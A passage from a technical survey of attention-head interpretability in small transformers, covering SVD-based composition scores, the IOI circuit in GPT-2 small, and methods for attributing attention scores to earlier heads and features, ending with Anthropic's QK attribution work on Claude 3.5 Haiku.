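which depends on the singular values. In GPT-2 small the typical chance score ranges from 0.036, when one direction dominates each matrix, to 0.29, when all 64 are equally strong. A single baseline for the whole model no longer works, and a pair of unrelated heads with even strengths can score higher than a connected pair with uneven ones. Anyone who uses this version has to compute a separate chance level for each pair, which is cheap because the singular values are already at hand. The Projection Kernel, which Yamagiwa and colleagues propose, avoids the problem by ignoring the strengths. It is the sum of the squared cosines $(q_j \cdot u_i)^2$ over all pairs of directions, so it depends only on how far the two heads'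 subspaces overlap. In GPT-2 small it ranges from 0 to 64, and its chance level is about 5.3 for every pair of heads.

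## Single directions that connect two heads

To find connections that the whole-head composition score dilutes, Merullo and colleagues split each head's matrix into 64 pieces and scored the pieces separately.

### Splitting a head into rank-one pieces

The singular value decomposition writes a head's OV matrix as a sum:

$$W_{OV} = \sum_{k=0}^{63} a_k\, u_k v_k^{\top} .$$

Here $v_k$ is the read direction of piece $k$, $a_k$ its strength and $u_k$ its write direction. Each piece has rank one, so all its outputs lie on a single line. The pieces are in order of decreasing strength. Computing them takes little compute, because $W_O$ and $W_V$ can first be reduced to 64 × 64 matrices, which avoids decomposing a full 768 × 768 matrix.

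The QK matrix splits in the same way, into pieces $b_k\, p_k q_k^{\top}$, and the attention score splits with it:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_k b_k\,(p_k \cdot x_i)(q_k \cdot x_j).$$

A term is large only if the stream at the attending position has a large component along $p_k$ and the stream at the other position has one along $q_k$.

To score a piece of head 1 against head 2, Merullo and colleagues put the piece into the composition score in place of the whole OV matrix. Let $M$ be $(W_{QK}^{2})^{\top}$ for queries, $W_{QK}^{2}$ for keys or $W_{OV}^{2}$ for values. The piece's score, and its relation to the whole-head score $C$, are

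$$C_k = \frac{\|M\,a_k u_k v_k^{\top}\|_F}{\|M\|_F\; a_k} = \frac{\|M u_k\|}{\|M\|_F}, \qquad C^2 = \sum_k \frac{a_k^2}{\sum_m a_m^2}\; C_k^2 .$$

The strength $a_k$ cancels out of the piece's score, so a weak piece can score as high as a strong one. The whole-head score instead weights each piece by its squared strength.

Below, L8H6.2 means piece 2 of the OV matrix of L8H6. Pieces are also counted from zero, so this is the head's third-strongest piece.

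### The inhibition and duplicate-token channels

Merullo and colleagues knew from the IOI study which heads interact, so they could check whether they could detect those connections from single pieces. For query composition, they scored the pieces of the S-inhibition heads against the name mover L9H9. L8H6.2 scored five standard deviations above the average for L8H6's pieces, whereas the largest of 64 normally distributed values is typically only a little over two standard deviations above the mean. The other S-inhibition heads also had one or two dominant pieces.

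For value composition, two pieces of the duplicate-token head L3H0, L3H0.1 and L3H0.2, stood out for their high scores with L7H9.6, a piece of an S-inhibition head. The score between two single pieces is the absolute cosine of the angle between the sender's write direction and the receiver's read direction. On long sequences of random tokens with some repetitions, the two L3H0 directions separated repeated tokens from the others quite well.

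By contrast, no piece of the previous-token head L4H11 stood out in key composition with the induction head L5H5. This fits the idea that an induction head needs many dimensions to tell thousands of tokens apart, although one pair of heads is little evidence.

A newer result is compatible with that idea, though it may seem to contradict it. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, pooled the whole-head composition scores of all heads in a model to find a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream. Deleting that subspace removed 82–96% of the induction ability of six models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. But two dimensions can be necessary for induction without carrying all the information about which token to match. The deletion also affects every component that uses the subspace, so it is weak evidence of how many dimensions connect any one pair of heads.

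### Changing one piece at a time

A high score means L9H9 can readily read a piece's output. To test whether the model depends on that output, Merullo and colleagues set the strength of one piece to zero, rebuilt the head's weights and ran the model on IOI prompts. They measured an inhibition score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and equals L9H9's attention weight on the correct name minus its weight on the first occurrence of the repeated name.

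Removing the highest-scoring piece from a single S-inhibition head usually reduced the inhibition score by 7–14%, but removing L7H3's piece had little effect. Reductions of 7–14% are plausible because the circuit has four S-inhibition heads, and the other three still send their signals.

The opposite test, keeping only the highest-scoring piece in each S-inhibition head, is more impressive. These four pieces out of 256 preserved over 40% of the inhibition score, which fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. Keeping each head's strongest piece instead left a score of only 0.04. So the directions in which these heads write most strongly are mostly not the ones that carry the inhibition signal, which helps explain why a score weighted by strength misses it.

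#### Switching the inhibited name

The next experiment examined what information the signal carries about the names. The researchers replaced a head's entire output with a chosen multiple of one piece's write direction. They used 200 IOI prompts, with the correct name first in 100 and the repeated name first in the other 100. Low multiples of L8H10.1's direction shifted L9H9's attention towards the second name and high multiples shifted it towards the first, regardless of which name was correct.

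The signal therefore concerns position and amounts to "avoid the first name" or "avoid the second". It cannot have contained the names, because the inserted vector came from the weights and was the same for every prompt. Random heads and pieces with other functions, such as L8H3.0, did not switch the names in this way. Adding or removing vectors in the plane of L3H0.1 and L3H0.2 at one name's position also changed which name L9H9 avoided.

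Intervening on a few directions can give misleading results, because the change may work through a route that the model does not normally use. Merullo and colleagues call this a subspace illusion. To check for it, they copied the activity along the inhibition directions between pairs of nearly identical prompts. This removed 97.5% of the average logit difference between the two names but made the model give the other prompt's answer in only 35% of cases. They compare this with results from Makelov and colleagues, who got 111.5% and 45.1% on the same two measures with a direction optimised for the task, and −8% and 0% with a baseline.

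These numbers show a large effect, but an illusion would also produce one. A better reason to trust the result is that the directions came from the weights, not from a search for the directions that would change the answer most, so there was less chance of finding an unusual route by accident.

### Recalling an item from a list

If the inhibition signal encodes position, it might also be useful for longer lists. Merullo and colleagues tested this with a task they call Laundry List. Each prompt names $N$ objects to buy, then repeats all but one in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. They created 250 prompts for each $N$ from 3 to 20. GPT-2 small becomes less accurate as the list grows and tends to choose the last object whether or not it is correct.

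Scaling a single inhibition piece could move L9H9's attention only to the first or last object. The researchers then varied three inhibition pieces together, trying every combination of multiples from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, or 9,261 settings per dataset. The settings formed orderly regions, each directing L9H9's attention to the object at one place in the list. The regions narrowed as the number of objects increased, and began to break up at around nine or ten objects.

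Choosing a setting from the right region raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for three objects. For eight objects it raised accuracy to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. These three directions can therefore steer the model to a chosen place in a list. But the intervention requires knowing the position of the correct answer, so it does not make the model better at working out which object is missing. Searching the same number of settings along three unrelated directions would show how much of the improvement comes from the search itself.

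Merullo and colleagues propose that the model fails on long lists because this space becomes too crowded. The fragmentation fits that explanation, but GPT-2 small could also fail at an earlier step, such as detecting which objects occur twice. The 51% result partly supports both explanations, because supplying the right position helps a lot but the model still fails about half the time.

### Finding circuits from the weights alone

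Merullo and colleagues also report finding most of the IOI circuit without running the model. They began with L7H9.6 and looked for earlier and later heads that scored highly with it. The circuit's heads stood out more clearly than with whole-head scores.

This search relied heavily on earlier work. The IOI study had already identified L7H9 as an S-inhibition head by running the model, and Merullo and colleagues had picked out piece 6 as the important one. They judged the result by eye, with the known members of the circuit circled. They did not choose a cutoff in advance, so it is hard to say how many heads outside the circuit would also have been selected.

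A search over all pairs of pieces needs a much stricter threshold than a search through the partners of one known piece, because comparing more pairs produces higher scores by chance. GPT-2 small has about 117 million pairs to compare across queries, keys and values. If all the directions were random, the best pair would still score about 0.2, nearly six times the typical chance score.

The researchers also ran a more open-ended search for any earlier component that scored highly against L9H9's queries. The highest-scoring component was L8H3.0, which the IOI study had not included in its circuit. Removing it lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01, so the strongest connection by this metric was almost irrelevant to IOI.

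L8H3 may have a different function, since in ordinary text it often attends to words that could plausibly come next. The researchers tested this on 84 pairs of likely and unlikely combinations of nouns and verbs, such as "pork" followed by "eating" or "drinking". About 35% of the head's attention went to likely nouns and about 5% to unlikely ones. However, steering L9H9 with L8H3.0's write direction raised its attention to the relevant word only from 9% to 12% on average, and inconsistently. The researchers used the weights to decide where to look, but they had to run the model to form a hypothesis about L8H3's function, which is still tentative.

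The pattern seen in GPT-2 small also appears in Pythia-160M. Path patching found one S-inhibition head, L6H6, and a single piece of it, L6H6.2, carried most of its signal. An induction head also had a high value composition score with this piece. Pythia uses rotary embeddings, so it has no single QK matrix to decompose, which Merullo and colleagues name as a limitation of their query and key scores.

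### Directions with different functions inside one head

If one piece of a head carries the inhibition signal, the other 63 may have other functions. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) look for such functions in GPT-2 small by decomposing the QK and OV matrices of every head and both weight matrices of every MLP. They include the biases, which most formulas for heads leave out, by appending a constant 1 to each input vector.

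They then train a mask, a number between 0 and 1 for each piece, to preserve the model's predictions while switching off as many pieces as possible. Switching off a QK piece removes it. A switched-off OV or MLP piece instead receives its input from a corrupted prompt, which differs slightly from the original and has a different answer, so the piece still contributes something, but nothing specific to the original prompt.

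| Task | Pieces switched off | KL divergence | Accuracy (masked / original) | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Completing a later year | 95.2% | 0.23 | not reported | 0.33 |

The KL divergence measures how far the masked model's predicted probabilities are from the original's, and zero means they are identical. Ahmad and colleagues describe the impact on performance as minimal for pronouns and years, but accuracy on IOI fell by nine percentage points. The low exact match for years is less of a concern because many different years can be correct. Ahmad and colleagues also report that their selected pieces preserved the predictions better than the strongest pieces or random ones, but they give no figures.

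The masks kept several QK pieces in the name mover L9H6. Its strongest piece gives a high score to the first token. The seventh strongest raises the scores of names (by 3.5 on average) and lowers those of verbs such as "went" (by 4.4), while the 28th responds most to names, especially when they first appear. In L9H9, another piece scores repeated names 2.3 points lower than first mentions. These descriptions come from a narrow set of sentences and may not hold in other text. Some are also weak. For example, a piece of L10H0 that supposedly favours the correct name does so in only 54–59% of cases, compared with 50% for a random choice between two names.

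Ahmad and colleagues ran a causal test with pronouns. They identified OV pieces whose output favours "he" or "she" and replaced each piece's activity with its average on prompts of the other gender. This changed 83.5% of the model's "he" predictions to "she", but only 4.7% of its "she" predictions to "he". Doubling the strength of the pieces raised these figures to 100% and 67%, and at five times the strength both were 100%.

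The paper's claim that such interventions flip predictions "with perfect accuracy" therefore holds only with amplification, which pushes the activity well beyond its usual range. Without amplification, the intervention still affected "she" more than the 4.7% figure suggests. It cut the average logit advantage of "she" by almost two thirds, from 2.84 to 1.01, but not enough to reverse most predictions.

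Strength was again a poor indicator of function. L11H7.0 has a strength of 22, more than twice that of any other gender- or number-related piece in the paper's selection, and writes in a direction associated with "her" and "herself". But it was almost equally active on "he" and "she" prompts, so it did not help the model choose between the two pronouns, and the training switched it off.

These masks do not identify connections between heads, because Ahmad and colleagues analyse each matrix separately. A natural next step would be to score L8H6.2 against each of L9H9's QK pieces to see whether L8H6.2 mainly affects the piece that lowers the scores of repeated names. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) combines pieces within a head. In its account, two tokens exchange information when they match the two directions of a QK piece and the attended token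 also matches the read direction of an OV piece. This links what a head moves to why it attends, which separate lists of QK and OV pieces do not do.

### Whether singular vectors are the right units

Every matrix, even a random one, has a singular value decomposition, so finding 64 pieces is not evidence that the model computes with them. The decomposition also requires the directions to be perpendicular, which the features a model uses need not be.

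The decomposition can mix features that a head handles separately. Suppose a head reads two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, and writes them along perpendicular directions $g_1$ and $g_2$, so its matrix is $g_1 f_1^{\top} + g_2 f_2^{\top}$. If the cosine between $f_1$ and $f_2$ is 0.6, the decomposition writes along $g_1 + g_2$ with strength 1.26 and along $g_1 - g_2$ with strength 0.63. Each piece mixes the two features equally. The same mixing occurs for any nonzero cosine, however small, if the features are equally strong.

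Unequal strengths help, but mainly for the stronger feature. If the head writes $f_1$ three times as strongly as $f_2$, the first piece's write direction is within about 12 degrees of $g_1$. The second piece's read direction must be perpendicular to the first's, which puts it about 40 degrees from $f_2$.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) examined when a head's singular vectors should match features. They trained a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions and one attention head, which had to attend whenever one chosen feature was in the query token and another was in the key token. After training, the head had a single large singular value, and its two singular vectors matched the two features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 pairs to detect, all 20 pairs matched singular vectors.

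The features themselves moved during training, and those that mattered to the head became perpendicular to the others because the model was also penalised for confusing features with one another. This answers the objection about perpendicular directions well, at least for one head. But in GPT-2 small, 144 heads and 12 MLPs share the residual stream, and an arrangement that works for one head may not work for the rest.

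Franco and colleagues also prove what the head learns when the features are fixed and only one pair matters. If $x_1$ is the query feature and the columns of $X$ are all the features that can occur in the query token, the head's query direction is proportional to

$$(XX^{\top})^{-1} x_1 .$$

This equals $x_1$, up to length, if the features are spread evenly in all directions. Otherwise the head learns a different direction, which detects $x_1$ well by compensating for the overlap between $x_1$ and the other features.

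Features in GPT-2 are too unevenly spread for the paper's guarantee of approximate alignment to apply. The guarantee requires a measure of unevenness below 0.5, but the paper's estimates for GPT-2, based on features found by sparse autoencoders, range from 10 to 55. In a toy model with comparable unevenness, the average cosine between features and singular vectors still stayed above 0.75. A cosine of 0.75 is well above the roughly 0.26 expected for random directions in 10 dimensions, but it corresponds to an angle of about 40 degrees.

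The evidence from real models is indirect, because nobody knows their true features. Franco and colleagues reasoned that if singular vectors match features, only a few QK pieces should account for a head's attention to a particular token. In Pythia-160M, one to four pieces were typically enough for the heads in the IOI circuit, and a small number was also enough for most heads they examined in GPT-2 on 128 prompts. Randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values the same removed this effect. The important pieces often had some of the smallest singular values, so a few large singular values cannot explain the effect either.

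This is strong evidence that singular vectors are better units than arbitrary directions, but it does not show that each one is a feature. If the matrix in the example above were a QK matrix, and a pair of tokens contained only $g_1$ and $f_1$, the first piece would account for 80% of the attention score even though it mixes both features equally.

The number of pieces also limits what they can represent. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 pieces, so if it responds to more than 64 features, some must share a piece. When the toy model had more features than pieces, the less important features shared a pair of singular vectors, while most of the other pairs still matched individual features. Parameter decomposition doesn't require the directions to be perpendicular, but the decomposition has to be trained.

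## Tracing an attention score on one prompt to earlier heads and features

The composition score between two heads is the same on every prompt, whether or not the model uses the connection between them. To find out which earlier heads affected a later head on a particular prompt, researchers run the model once, record its activations, and divide the later head's attention score among the components that contributed to its input.

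### The score as a sum over pairs

Splitting the residual stream into one head's output and everything else gave the four-term formula for Q- and K-composition. The same algebra works for any number of parts. If $x_i = \sum_a o_i^a$, where $o_i^a$ is what part $a$ adds to the stream at position $i$, then

$$\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\; s_{ij} = \sum_a \sum_b\, (o_i^a)^{\top} W_{QK}\, o_j^b .$$

Each term comes from one part at the attending position and one part at the position that may receive attention. The parts can be any vectors that add up to the residual stream, such as the outputs of heads and MLPs, features, or the outputs of subcomponents. In GPT-2 small, the input to L9H9 at each position is the sum of 119 parts (two embeddings, 108 heads and nine MLPs), so each score has 14,161 terms.

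Summing the terms for one part at the attending position gives that part's contribution through the queries, $(o_i^a)^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$. A part's contribution through the keys is $x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, o_j^b$. The query contributions add up to the whole score, as do the key contributions, so adding both sets together would count every term twice.

GPT-2 also adds learned biases to its queries and keys, which gives three more terms:

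$$(W_Q x_i + b_Q)\cdot(W_K x_j + b_K) = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j + b_Q^{\top} W_K x_j + b_K^{\top} W_Q x_i + b_Q \cdot b_K .$$

*Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024) combines all four terms into a single matrix product by appending a constant 1 to every stream vector. The last two terms are the same for every position $j$, so they don't affect the attention pattern. The term $b_Q^{\top} W_K x_j$ does affect it, by making the head favour certain tokens regardless of the query.

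The standard deviation in layer normalisation depends on all the parts together. The usual solution is to treat its recorded value as a constant and divide every part by it. The terms then add up exactly to the recorded score, but they do not predict how the score would change if a part were removed, because removing it would also change the standard deviation.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) shows that rotary embeddings can be handled with a single QK matrix, rather than one for every distance between tokens, if the stream vectors absorb the rotation. This works because $W_Q$ normally has full rank, so for any rotated query there is a stream vector that $W_Q$ maps to it. The same holds for keys. The change to the stream vectors is linear, so the score still splits into parts.

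### Why the largest term may not matter

A head's attention to a position depends on its scores for all positions, so explaining one score exactly does not explain where the head attends. Suppose a head's scores for three positions are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax turns them into attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A pair of parts that adds 5 to every score does not change these weights, even though it may be the largest term in each score. Another pair that adds 1 to only the third score changes the weights to 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21, which reduces attention to the first position without changing that position's score.

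Pairs of the first kind are common. If an earlier head attends to the first token from every position, it writes the same vector at every position, so it adds nearly the same amount to all of a later head's scores. An explanation of the later head's attention that lists only the largest terms for the attended token would include this contribution and omit the one that increases attention to a competing token.

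### The few directions behind one attention score

In GPT-2 small, most earlier heads write something into the dimensions that a given later head reads. When Franco and Crovella ranked earlier heads by their total contribution to the name movers L9H9 and L10H0, many heads had high values, and the known connections from the S-inhibition heads did not stand out.

To filter out the noise, Franco and Crovella split each score into the 64 terms $b_k\,(p_k \cdot x_i)(q_k \cdot x_j)$ from the QK matrix's singular value decomposition. For a given pair of tokens, a few of these terms are usually large and positive. They define the noise as the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less, and the signal as the rest. For example, if the terms are 6, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −2, the noise is the last four, which add up to −1, because including the 3 would make the sum positive. The signal is 6 and 3, which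 add up to 9, slightly more than the full total of 8.

The signal typically contained at most 20 of the 64 terms, and often only two or three. The number varied with the head's function. The previous-token head L4H11 mainly used one piece of its QK matrix, presumably because it only has to detect adjacent positions. The S-inhibition head L8H6 regularly used about six pieces, and the duplicate-token head L3H0, which has to compare whole tokens, used a wide range. Scores were also sparse on the openings of 256 unrelated texts. When Franco and colleagues followed models through training for their study of singular vectors, sparsity developed much as it did in their toy model.

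To trace a score back through the model, Franco and Crovella proceed as follows.

1. They start with a head that puts more than half of its attention on one token, excluding the first token of the text.
2. They find the set $S$ of signal pieces for that pair of tokens.
3. They calculate how much each earlier head wrote along the signal directions at each of the two positions. For the attending position, the formula is $\sum_{k \in S} \sqrt{b_k}\; p_k \cdot o_i$, adjusted for normalisation.
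4. They keep the smallest set of heads that accounts for at least 70% of the total at that position, then repeat the procedure for each of these heads that itself puts more than half of its attention on one token.

The formula in step 3 approximates a head's share of the score. The exact share is $\sum_{k \in S} b_k\,(p_k \cdot o_i)(q_k \cdot x_j)$, which also depends on how well the other token matches each $q_k$. The square root divides the strength of a piece evenly between the two tokens, so two equally strong pieces count the same even if the attended token matches one of them three times as well.

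#### Results on indirect object identification

Franco and Crovella traced 256 IOI prompts, starting from the three name movers. With the filter, L8H6 stood out among the inputs to both L9H9 and L10H0, and L7H3 and L7H9 also stood out for L9H9. The most frequent connections linked 21 heads, including 11 of the 16 that the IOI study had identified and that such a trace could reach, for a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.69. If these figures count the three name movers, which are in the trace from the start, they somewhat overstate how well the method finds known heads. Excluding the name movers would leave 8 of 13 known heads and 10 others.

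Some of the others may be real. For instance, L2H8 attends to the verb and contributes to both L4H11 and L8H6, though the IOI study did not discuss it. To test individual connections, the researchers subtracted the signal from the sending head's output, or only from the receiving head's input. They also tried adding the signal a second time. Almost every removal they tested made the model worse at the task, and boosting the same connections made it better. These edits changed the residual stream very little, and the cosine similarity between the original and altered stream was generally above 0.999.

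Removing some signals from the input to L9H6, however, lowered its attention score as expected but improved the model's answers. A correct explanation of why a head attends to a token therefore doesn't establish that its attention helps with the task.

The method also ignores MLPs and all negative terms. Franco and Crovella found that when a head does not attend to a token, the score again comes from a few pieces, but completely different ones. So the traces explain why heads attend to tokens, but not why they don't.

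### Taking the competing tokens into account

The 2024 method uses only the attended token's score, so it cannot exclude contributions that raise every score equally. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) address the stricter problem of finding a small set of components and a small subspace such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written into that subspace.

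Franco and Crovella, in *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, the poster for the same paper, replace the softmax with a linear quantity called relative attention. It is the token's score minus the average score of its competitors:

$$\rho_{ij} = s_{ij} - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{m \neq j} s_{im},$$

where $n$ is the number of positions the head can attend to. Because $\rho$ is linear in the scores, it splits into pieces and components in the same way as they do. The method first chooses the smallest set of pieces that accounts for all of $\rho$, then the smallest set of components that does so within those pieces.

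If a token's attention weight is above $1/n$, its relative attention $\rho$ is positive, because an above-average exponentiated score implies an above-average score. Removing enough contributions to bring $\rho$ to zero therefore reduces the token's weight to $1/n$ or less, provided the normalisation stays fixed. The method can thus identify a change sufficient to do this without running the softmax.

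But relative attention weights all competing positions equally, whereas the softmax weights those with high scores far more heavily. The table shows what happens to the first position when a part adds something to the scores 2, 1 and 0.

| Added to the three scores | Change in the first score | Change in relative attention | Change in attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |
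| 0, 1, 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.20 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.09 |

Strengthening the second position reduces attention by more than twice as much as strengthening the third, but both reduce relative attention by the same amount. With hundreds of tokens, most competing positions have negligible weight, so the average can depend mainly on them.

ACC++, the 2026 version by Franco and colleagues, uses the actual softmax instead. It treats each combination of an earlier component and a singular direction as a candidate and ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight. It then removes them in that order, recalculating the weight after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold.

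On IOI, the resulting graphs average 154 connections per prompt in GPT-2 small, down from 639, and 215 in Gemma-2 2B, down from 7,086. Most of the remaining connections use a single direction. Franco and colleagues attribute part of the reduction to dropping the linear stand-in for the softmax, which had let in components that the head's attention did not depend on. But the procedure also stops as soon as the head no longer attends to the token, so it can omit components that contributed but were not needed to reach the threshold. An MLP can appear as a source, but the method does not trace what caused its output.

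#### Different prompts, different signals

Franco and colleagues used ACC++ to compare circuits between individual prompts. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, depending on whether the correct name came before or after the repeated one. Many signals were the same in both groups, but the signals L9H9 received at the final "to" were very different and had a negative cosine similarity between groups. In Pythia-160M, the circuits instead grouped by the wording of the sentence.

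The researchers interpret the two groups in GPT-2 small as distinct mechanisms. When the correct name came second, several heads marked it with a feature that a language model labelled "second item in a parallel pair", and L8H6 wrote the same feature at "to". When the correct name came first, the labels were vaguer and referred to repeated or parallel structures.

At least part of this difference may have a simpler explanation. The inhibition signal that Merullo and colleagues studied encodes position, so it should change when the names switch places, even if the mechanism stays the same. The negative cosine similarity fits this well. The labels are also weak evidence for separate mechanisms, because only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2 2B had a label that described the signal significantly better than it described random text.

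In either case, averaging over prompts would hide the difference, and the same is true across languages. IOI circuits in the multilingual model mGPT grouped first by name order and then by language, even though the languages shared many heads.

### Signed paths from the output to the input

An attention score explains only one step of the computation. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) presents UNPACK, an algorithm that traces the whole computation backwards from the predicted token, including through MLPs. UNPACK needs only one forward pass and no gradients.

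Every component starts with credit equal to its direct contribution to the logit of the predicted token. A head then divides its credit among the positions it attended to, based on each position's attention weight and how far its value points in the direction that matters for the output. The algorithm splits each position's credit equally among keys, queries and values, and within each branch it passes the credit to earlier components in proportion to their contributions.

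| Branch | Contribution of earlier component $a$ | Position where the path continues |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | $x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, o_j^a$ | $j$, the attended position |
| Queries | $(o_i^a)^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$ | $i$, the attending position |
| Values | $(W_V o_j^a) \cdot (W_V x_j)$ | $j$, the attended position |

For an MLP, the credit goes first to its neurons and then to the components that contributed to each neuron's input. Repeating this until all paths reach the embeddings gives a list of paths such as "from the repeated name, through the values of L8H6, to the output". Each path has a positive or negative credit, depending on whether it supported the prediction.

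Dividing credit in proportion to contributions becomes unstable when the contributions nearly cancel. If two components contribute 5 and −4.9, the total is 0.1, and their shares would be 50 and −49 times the original credit. Chen and colleagues keep the size of the denominator at or above 0.8 times the sum of the absolute contributions. In this example the denominator becomes 7.92, and the shares are 0.63 and −0.62. Without such a minimum, the algorithm ranked input tokens little better than chance.

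The equal division between the branches is a convention and does not depend on the data, so credit for a path through keys is not really comparable to credit for a path through values. Comparisons within a branch do not have this problem.

#### Finding the known IOI connections

Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on 100 IOI prompts in GPT-2 small. They started from the receiving heads of the connections that path patching had established and ranked all earlier heads by credit in each branch. The table gives the median rank of the highest-ranked head with the expected function, and how often any such head appeared.

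| Sending heads and receiving branch | Rank without layer 0 | Found without layer 0 | Rank with layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to name movers' queries | 1 | 100% | 3 |
| S-inhibition heads to name movers' keys | 10 | 48% | 21 |
| Duplicate-token heads to S-inhibition heads' values | 1 | 95% | 1 |
| Induction heads to S-inhibition heads' values | 2 | 96% | 5 |
| Previous-token heads to induction heads' keys | 3 | 98% | 7 |

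The second row is the only one that does not correspond to a connection from the IOI study, and its rank is much worse. So the algorithm recovers both which heads are connected and which input of the receiving head the connection uses. The test is somewhat lenient, because a whole group counts as found if just one of its heads ranks high.

Excluding layer 0 matters because its heads receive large amounts of credit on any prompt. To check whether this credit was related to the task, Chen and colleagues used similar prompts with three different names, so that no name was repeated. The share of credit that S-inhibition heads passed to the duplicate-token head L3H0 fell from 4.4% to 0.2%, and the share for the induction head L5H5 fell from 3.0% to 0.25%. The share for L0H1, the other duplicate-token head, rose from 10.8% to 14.7%.

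Chen and colleagues suggest that layer-0 heads act like a bias present in every text. In the key branch, the method of dividing credit may partly explain why these heads rank near the top, because it uses the attended token's score without subtracting the scores of the other tokens. A component that raises all the scores equally therefore receives credit for attention it did not influence. This cannot be the whole explanation, since layer-0 heads also rank near the top in the value branch, where the division of credit does not use attention scores.

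A component's output may be essential to the model even if it stays the same across prompts. Path patching would not detect this, because it replaces the output with the component's output on another prompt, which is identical. The methods therefore disagree about layer 0 partly because path patching counts only contributions that change with the task as connections, while the other method counts all contributions. To identify which contributions change with the task, Chen and colleagues had to run a second set of prompts, which gives up some of the advantage of needing only one pass.

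The paper measures the strength of a connection between two components differently, as the standard deviation, over all positions, of the sender's contribution to the receiver's scores. This measure does account for the softmax. Adding 5 to the score at every position gives a strength of zero, while adding 1 at only the second or only the third of three positions gives 0.47. The measure does not show which position gains attention or how high the scores at the other positions are.

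Chen and colleagues added up these strengths over all later heads and compared the totals with the damage from hiding a component's output from those heads. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the average rank correlation within a layer was between 0.72 and 0.86. That is good evidence for the totals, but the individual connections could still be wrong if their errors cancel out.

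### Features as the parts

Knowing that L8H6 contributed to a score leaves open what information it supplied. At Anthropic, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, therefore use features as the parts. They find these with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct each activation vector as a combination of a few directions from a large set. Such a reconstruction is never perfect, so the stream at position $i$ is

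$$x_i = \sum_f z_{f,i}\, v_f + c + e_i ,$$

where $z_{f,i}$ is the activation of feature $f$, $v_f$ its direction, $c$ a constant bias and $e_i$ the reconstruction error. Multiplying out the score gives a term for every pair of features,

$$z_{f,i}\; z_{g,j}\; v_f^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_g ,$$

along with terms that involve the bias or the error on one or both sides. Kamath and colleagues call these terms QK attributions. They add up to the whole score, and the researchers inspect the largest ones. If the error terms are large, the attributions add up correctly but leave much of the attention unexplained. Rotary embeddings also make the scores depend on positions, which the features in the stream need not represent.

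The number of pairs is another difficulty. If 100 features are active at each position, one score in one head has 10,000 feature pairs. *Progress on Attention*, an earlier update from the same team (Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues), proposes training special query and key features that each interact with only one partner. A score would then need one term per feature instead of one per pair.

QK attributions have the same problem with the softmax as attributions to heads. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms, including negative ones, for competing positions, but they have to look for important inhibitory effects by hand. Subtracting a pair's average contribution to the other positions, as relative attention does, would at least lower the ranking of pairs that raise every score equally.

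#### Head loadings

A large model has many heads, so researchers also need to know which attention scores are worth explaining. Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs show how features affect one another on a prompt, but they treat attention patterns as fixed and combine the effects of all heads. For example, a graph might show that a feature on one token contributed to a feature on a later token, but not which head moved the information or why that head attended to the earlier token.

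Kamath and colleagues add a head loading for each head $h$ to every connection in the graph. For a feature $f$ at position $j$ and a feature $g$ at position $i$ in the next layer, it is

$$\ell_h = z_{f,j}\; z_{g,i}\; \big(v_g^{\top} W_{OV}^{h}\, v_f\big)\; A_{ij}^{h} .$$

The bracket measures how strongly the head's OV matrix turns $f$ into $g$, and $A_{ij}^{h}$ is the attention weight. A head can have a small loading even if it attends strongly to the right token, because it may copy something else from that token. The loadings of all heads in the layer add up to the part of the connection due to attention.

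This formula works only for neighbouring layers. Between features five layers apart in GPT-2 small, information could take $13^5$, or 371,293, routes, because it can skip each layer's attention or pass through any of its 12 heads. This count excludes the choice of positions along the way. Kamath and colleagues avoid this growth by finding features in the residual stream at every layer, so each connection spans only one layer and any path through several heads passes through a feature between them.

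However, these connections also pass through MLPs, which are nonlinear, so the graphs rely on gradients there and may describe only how the model behaves very close to the prompt. The team also tried features that describe the outputs of attention layers, but the errors built up from layer to layer and dominated the results.

There is also evidence that a single head is often too small a unit. Jermyn and colleagues trained replacements for an attention layer, letting each feature mix several heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. The important heads for a connection may thus be a group that works together, as the steering experiments also suggest.

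### Steering tests in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Kamath and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on several prompts. They tested their explanations by steering, which means strengthening or weakening a feature and observing how the model's prediction changes.

#### "Aunt Sally"

The first prompt is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". This is induction, and the earlier attribution graph showed only that the model copied "Sally" from its first occurrence. According to the QK attributions, two kinds of interaction directed attention there, one favouring any name and the other favouring names of aunts and uncles.

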